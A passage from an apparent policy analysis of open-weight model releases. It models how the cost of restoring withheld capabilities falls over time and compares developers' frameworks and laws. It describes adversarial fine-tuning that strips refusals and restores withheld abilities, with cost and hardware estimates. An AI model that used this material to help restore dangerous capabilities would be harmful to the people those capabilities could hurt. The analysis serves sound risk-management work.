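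If three of the other four adopted a discounted criterion and withheld their models, the rate would fall to 0.2 and the chance of no substitute after a year would rise to 82 per cent. Each developer's argument holds if the others behave as it expects, but the group has no independent reason to do so. NTIA's warning that one unsafe open model doesn't make it wise to publish another applies more strongly to models that don't exist yet.

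Gomes replies that no single country can contain the spread of open models, because copies cross borders easily, and that restricting them without offering an alternative may push users towards less supervised providers. He points to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that a Chinese company published in January 2025 despite American limits on chip exports. A developer who ignored such releases would withhold a model without improving safety.

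Both points are correct, and a developer can account for both by asking which substitutes would exist even if every developer who accepts the criterion applied it. Models that people can already download count in full, as do models from companies that publish without regard to the capability in question. A release should count for less if the developer predicts it only because open models have usually caught up within months.

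The measured lag of open models is a poor guide to capabilities that all open developers withhold, because Epoch AI's index combines benchmarks of general ability, which developers compete to improve. An open model can be four months behind on that index and still lack knowledge of a subject that its developer filtered out. In computer security, substitutes do exist, since Kimi K3 assisted with offensive tasks without resistance. In biology, where OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, a developer would need to check what each competing model can do.

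### A capability that will be free elsewhere in six months

Suppose a developer is about to publish a speech model without voice cloning. Restoring that ability would cost $1 million, the set amount is $100,000, and the restoration cost falls fivefold a year. Another company will publish a complete voice-cloning model in six months, whatever anyone else does.

With a three-year horizon, the discounted cost is $8,000 and the release fails. But the barrier is useful for only six months, and by then the cost has fallen only to about $447,000, so the release passes with or without discounting. Using the three-year horizon would have needlessly kept a useful model from the public.

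Discounting matters slightly if restoration starts at $150,000. The cost then falls to $100,000 after three months, which leaves three months in which this release is the cheapest route to voice cloning. The developer can accept that exposure or avoid it by waiting to publish until the other model appears. Either choice seems defensible for most voice models.

This example assumes that the rival company will release its model, a forecast that deserves as much scrutiny as the forecast of costs. Brooks notes that Meta, long a champion of open models, delayed the release of its largest one and suggested that it might keep future systems closed. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival cancels and nobody else releases a comparable model. In the $1 million case, the developer then faces a 30 per cent chance of 1.6 years' exposure within the three-year horizon, or about six months on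 average.

### A capability that no developer offers

Suppose every developer withholds an ability, in open and closed models alike, and defences against it will take five years. No substitute will arrive in that time unless somebody trains one from scratch. The release-time estimate is of very little use to the developer in this case, because the barrier has to last through five years of improvements in chips, methods and tools.

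The lack of substitutes also slows the fall in cost, because distillation and synthetic data both need a model that already has the capability. If data and labour get only 10 per cent cheaper each year, the compute-heavy release crosses the threshold after 6.6 years and passes. If they get 20 per cent cheaper, it crosses after 3.3 years and has an exposure of 1.7 years. A developer has to discount the cost judged at release in this case, though the release may still pass.

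Another problem with universal withholding is that an attacker will choose whichever partial release is cheapest to restore. Adding a release can therefore lower the cost of getting the capability but never raise it. Suppose a data-heavy model is already public and a developer wants to add a compute-heavy one. Restoring either costs $1 million on release day, so the new model seems to add no risk. After three years, restoring the old model costs $411,000 and restoring the new one costs $109,000. The new release has cut the cost of the capability by almost three-quarters, which a comparison of release-day costs would miss.

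The first restorer's cost also matters more here, since publishing the result would give everyone a capability that no developer was willing to offer.

### When discounting changes the decision

A developer must discount its release-time cost estimate for later years when restoring the capability would lead to serious harm, no independent substitute is likely before restoration becomes affordable, and defences will take longer to prepare than the barrier might last. The original estimate then systematically overstates the protection. The developer should assume the fastest fall in cost it considers plausible, because it can't correct an optimistic mistake after an open release.

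Discounting is pointless when a substitute that doesn't depend on the developer's own choice will arrive first, as in the voice-cloning example, or when restoration already costs almost nothing on release day, as it did for Chameleon.

Between these cases, discounting is optional. If the possible harm is modest and people can recover from it, a developer may reasonably accept a year or two of exposure in exchange for the benefits of openness. Discounting is also optional when a release passes at every plausible rate, though the developer needs a rough projection to find that out. If the only alternative is to publish the complete model, the partial release is safer however far the cost later falls, and the projection is then mainly useful for estimating how long defenders have.

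## How release policies and laws treat costs after release

No developer appears to have published a rule for judging releases by the cost of restoring withheld capabilities, whether at release or in later years. Several developers now test what an outsider could do with a model's weights after further training, but they use the methods available at release. They usually decide whether to release the model by comparing the result with models that people can already download.

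### Attackers and their budgets

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve AI developers' safety policies as of April 2026. Only Magic, an American start-up, named a sum of money. Its 2024 policy described a danger level at which a malicious person with the skills of a computer-science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. The three months are the length of the attack, not a period after release. The sum is fixed, but if the computing a dollar buys grows at Epoch AI's rate of 49 per cent a year, $1 million will buy about seven times as much after five years.

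Most of the other policies either don't describe the attacker or use labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" without defining them. Zhang points out that open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published almost nothing about the attackers they have in mind, even though they can't add protection after release.

Meta goes further than most in considering costs. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026, Meta writes that it "may take into account monetary costs" and other obstacles, such as access to computing power or a laboratory, but it gives no amount. For an open release, Meta assumes that attackers can train the model further, and it trains the model on the dangerous subject to estimate the most they could get out of it. This would give a restoration cost if Meta also published the resources used in that training.

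Meta builds one kind of budget into its tests, the number of attempts. It starts with simple hacking challenges and rates a model as moderate risk or lower if, in every category, its chance of solving a challenge within ten attempts is below 75 per cent. A model that solves each challenge 12 per cent of the time has a 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or 72 per cent, chance of success within ten independent attempts, so it stays under the limit. If running the same model later costs a third as much, an attacker with the same budget can make 30 attempts, and the chance rises to 98 per cent.

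Before releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran them through its tests on weapons and hacking. The company does not specify an attacker budget or how long the result should hold. Training a model to comply also brings out only hidden abilities and does not measure the cost of teaching it missing ones. Thinking Machines hopes that developers can withhold dangerous biology knowledge by curating the training data. Testing a model built that way would require adding the missing knowledge.

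*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing and trained it to perform malicious tasks. This simulated a strong attacker with an AI company's staff and tools, but only the tools available in mid-2025. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge in biology. The best models on that test were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Simulating a strong attacker allows for some future progress, since a weaker attacker may be able to do the same in a few years. How many years depends on the costs, which can't be worked out from a test score alone.

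In 2026, Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which describes attackers by equipment and skill instead of money. Ordinary users run what others have made, skilled developers have a single machine and public LoRA tools, professional teams can retrain a whole model, and well-resourced actors have means comparable to those of the model's developer. A single machine will be more powerful in 2029 than in 2026, so the description of a skilled developer keeps up with hardware, as a fixed number of computing hours would not. But Concordia AI and Z.AI don't ask developers to estimate what each group will be able to do in later years.

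### Comparing a release with existing models

OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard is "a moving target". DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests, and each such release raises the level against which the next developer compares its own model. Özcan and colleagues had already noted in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. Concordia AI and Z.AI warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even when each looks acceptable.

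Thinking Machines used the same comparison for Inkling. It found that models at least as capable in the dangerous fields could already be downloaded. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, and none found abilities that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open models. The company also considered whether harmful abilities could be easier to use because Inkling handles several modalities or is easy to customise.

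Meta compared Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, with other open models when it released it in August 2026. According to a copy of the model card, Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the model falls outside Meta's definition of "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, Meta's larger model. Meta assessed it anyway, as a precaution. It inferred that the hacking and loss-of-control risks were moderate or lower because Muse Spark had received that rating and Glimmer is weaker. For chemistry and biology, it ran six public tests. Glimmer scored about the same as two open models of its size and below Kimi K3, a larger one, on all six. Meta concluded that Glimmer was "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release".

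The card describes no adversarial fine-tuning and no attacker budget, though models with similar scores can differ greatly in how much they cost to retrain. At QLoRA's 0.65 bytes per weight, Glimmer needs about 19 GB of memory, which fits on one consumer GPU. A model that scores higher but needs a rack of chips may be harder for most people to adapt for harm, so a table of scores can make the smaller model look safer than it is.

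Comparing a new model with an existing one can avoid the forecast that a restoration-cost criterion needs. If the two models' restoration costs fall together, the new release adds little risk in any year, however fast they fall. This advantage disappears when one cost is mostly compute and the other mostly data, as with the two $1 million releases compared earlier.

### Reviews after publication

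Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend a stricter safety margin for open weights, meaning that a developer should treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They give no figure for the difference. They also advise developers to judge risk partly by how well society can cope at the time of release.

Concordia AI and Z.AI want developers to test a model again after any material change in its training data, post-training methods, design, tools or form of release. These are mainly changes that the developer makes itself, so a new fine-tuning recipe from somebody else would not clearly trigger a new test, even if it halved the cost of restoring a withheld capability. If a developer later decides that a published model belongs in the "red zone" of unacceptable risk, they accept that it cannot recall the weights and look to others to limit the harm. For example, sites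 that host models can check who downloads them and monitor how people use them.

Meta comes closest to stating a horizon. It promises to review its framework at least once a year and to judge whether the framework will be adequate for the next 12 months. The review covers the company's procedures and doesn't require a forecast for each model, but it would help if Meta also applied it to published models. Restoring the withheld capabilities of the compute-heavy release in the earlier projection costs $109,000 after three years and $83,000 after four. A review at three years that looked 12 months ahead would predict the failure about four months before it happened. Meta could then warn defenders, but it would be too late to stop the release.

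Thinking Machines plans to widen access in stages, from a hosted model for a few users to monitored general use and perhaps to open weights. Hosted fine-tuning, such as its own Tinker service, can come in between. The company writes that a model held back today can become less risky as defences improve. But a model that was safe to publish in 2026 may be riskier by 2029 if its withheld capabilities have become easy to restore. The company has promised a fuller framework with stop conditions, which could include the expected fall in restoration costs.

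Two companies have staged releases in this way. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened hosted access, and published the weights after finishing its safety tests. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta promised on 10 August 2026 to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Meta released them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*, Meta gave the model extra safety training because outsiders can modify it, and said it had met criteria from a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework".

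That staging gave defenders about nine weeks' notice, but the tools were available as soon as the weights were public. On the day of release, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced support for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the model. The main remaining barrier is the model's size. It has 816 billion weights, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), and would fill 23 consumer cards even with QLoRA.

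### Laws that can change their thresholds

Lawmakers have addressed falling costs more directly. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the same article, the European Commission must amend that threshold when necessary to account for developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does so through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to block.

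The article doesn't specify which way the threshold should move. It should fall if the aim is to keep covering models of a given ability, and rise if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, because leading developers train with more computation every year. At Ho and colleagues' rate of 2.8 times a year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take about 5 × 10²³ in 2027. The article's stated purpose is for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, which fits the aim of covering only the most advanced models better. A criterion based on restoration cost needs a falling threshold, since the withheld capability stays equally dangerous when better models appear.

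The EU AI Act exempts developers who publish weights from some obligations, but The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Developers of those models have to evaluate them, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. Someone who modifies a model can also become legally responsible as its provider if the change significantly alters its abilities or risks. In principle that covers a person who restores a withheld capability, but a criminal who does it privately is unlikely to comply.

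California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. If someone fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, the result would have counted as a new covered model with its own developer. Otherwise, it would have remained a derivative of the original, and the original developer's duties would have extended to it. The bill would have let a state agency revise the computing thresholds from 2027 but adjusted the dollar amounts only for inflation.

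Ten million dollars is a high limit for fine-tuning, more than twice the $4.2 million estimated earlier for training the larger gpt-oss model. Nearly every restoration in the published research would have cost less, which would have left the original developer answerable for it. As chips got cheaper, $10 million would also have covered more computation, so the developer's responsibility could have widened without a new vote. A fixed sum in a restoration-cost criterion would instead protect less over time, because the developer checks it only on release day and attackers can later do more with the same money.

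Lawmakers can lower a legal threshold after a model is released, and the new threshold can place duties on the model's developer, but it can't bring the weights back. Before publishing a model, a developer therefore has to allow for later falls in the cost of restoring withheld capabilities.

### One release under several rules

Suppose a developer is ready in January 2027 to publish a scientific language model without the encoder that reads a sensitive kind of laboratory measurement. The set amount is $100,000. Restoring the ability would cost $600,000, with $480,000 for compute and $120,000 for data and labour. As in the earlier projections, the cost of compute falls to a fifth each year, and the cost of data and labour falls by 20 per cent. Defences should be ready in January 2030, so the horizon is three years. The restoration cost is $192,000 after one year, $96,000 after two and $65,000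 after three, and it falls below the set amount after 23 months.

Under the plain criterion, the developer publishes at once and users get everything except the withheld ability. The barrier then fails 13 months before the defences arrive. Some of those 13 months of exposure may not matter, because another model could supply the ability first. If substitutes arrive at an average rate of 0.3 a year, the expected exposure before any substitute arrives is about six months.

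The simplest correction is to multiply the set amount by a fixed safety factor. With a factor of five, the release needs a restoration cost above $500,000 and passes, with the same exposure as before. With a factor of ten, it needs $1 million and fails. No factor suits every release. If the same $600,000 consisted of $120,000 for compute and $480,000 for data and labour, restoration would still cost $247,000 in 2030, yet a factor of ten would block that release too. The rule requires no forecasting and leaves little room for argument at the time of release, though the choice of factor is itself open to argument.

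A developer can instead require the lowest projected cost within the horizon to exceed $100,000. Here it is $65,000, so the release fails this test. Delaying the release by a year doesn't help much, because the cost in January 2030 depends mostly on prices and methods at that date, regardless of when the weights came out. Since a release can't be withdrawn, the developer has to hold the weights back for the full three years, including the 23 months in which the barrier would have worked.

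The result also depends on how quickly costs fall, which is disputed. If compute gets cheaper only as fast as chips improve, by a factor of 1.49 a year, the cost in 2030 is about $207,000 and the release passes. A developer who wants to publish therefore has an incentive to use that rate.

Staged access recovers part of what users lose. The developer hosts the model from January 2027, offers monitored fine-tuning, and checks every six months whether a substitute has appeared. It publishes the weights once one has, or in January 2030 at the latest. If substitutes appear at a rate of 0.3 a year, the average wait is about 26 months. Until then, users can't inspect the weights or run the model on private data without sending that data to the developer. The developer pays for hosting and monitoring and must protect the weights from theft.

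Developers can also use the checks to replace guesses about costs with evidence, for instance by paying a team to attempt the restoration each year with current methods. The team won't find everything that thousands of outsiders with the weights would find, so a low cost is more informative than a high one.

Developers can change the release itself by filtering literature on the sensitive subject out of the training data. The published part of this model was trained on that literature, which is one reason why restoring the withheld capability takes only $120,000 of data and labour. If filtering raised that figure to $400,000, restoration would cost $880,000 on release day and $209,000 after three years, and the cost would fall below the set amount after about 6.2 years. The release would then pass even the projected-cost rule.

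Filtering the training data adds little computation if done before pretraining, but here the model is finished, so the developer has to train it again. That might take four months and, for a model like the larger gpt-oss, $4.2 million of chip time. Scientists who work on the filtered subject permanently lose a useful tool, although they can still put documents into the prompt, as an attacker can.

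| Rule | Decision in January 2027 | Wait for the weights | Average exposure before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost on release day above $100,000 | Publish | None | 6 months |
| Cost on release day above $500,000 | Publish | None | 6 months |
| Cost on release day above $1 million | Withhold | 36 months | None |
| Lowest projected cost above $100,000 | Withhold | 36 months | None |
| Staged access, checked every six months | Host | 26 months on average | None |
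| Data filtering | Retrain, then publish | 4 months | None |

The exposure column counts only months in which no substitute exists. Under both rules that withhold the model, release would come earlier if the developer repeated its assessment when a substitute appeared.

The best rule depends on how much harm a month of exposure does compared with the benefit of a month of open use. Withholding for three years gives up 36 months of open use to avoid six months of exposure, so publishing at once is better unless a month of exposure does about six times as much harm as a month of open use does good. Staged access gives up much less if hosted fine-tuning captures most of the benefits of openness, as Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, writes that it does. If hosting supplies 70 per cent of the benefit, users lose the equivalent of about eight months of open use over 26 months of hosting.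 Staged access is then better than publishing at once if a month of exposure does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a month of open use does good.

All of these figures depend on rates that the developer chooses when it has a finished model and a commercial reason to release it. Zhang proposes that developers specify their assumptions about attackers before they run any tests, as medical researchers register their analysis plans before they see the data. A developer could likewise publish the assumed yearly fall in costs, the horizon and the set amount before it starts training the model.
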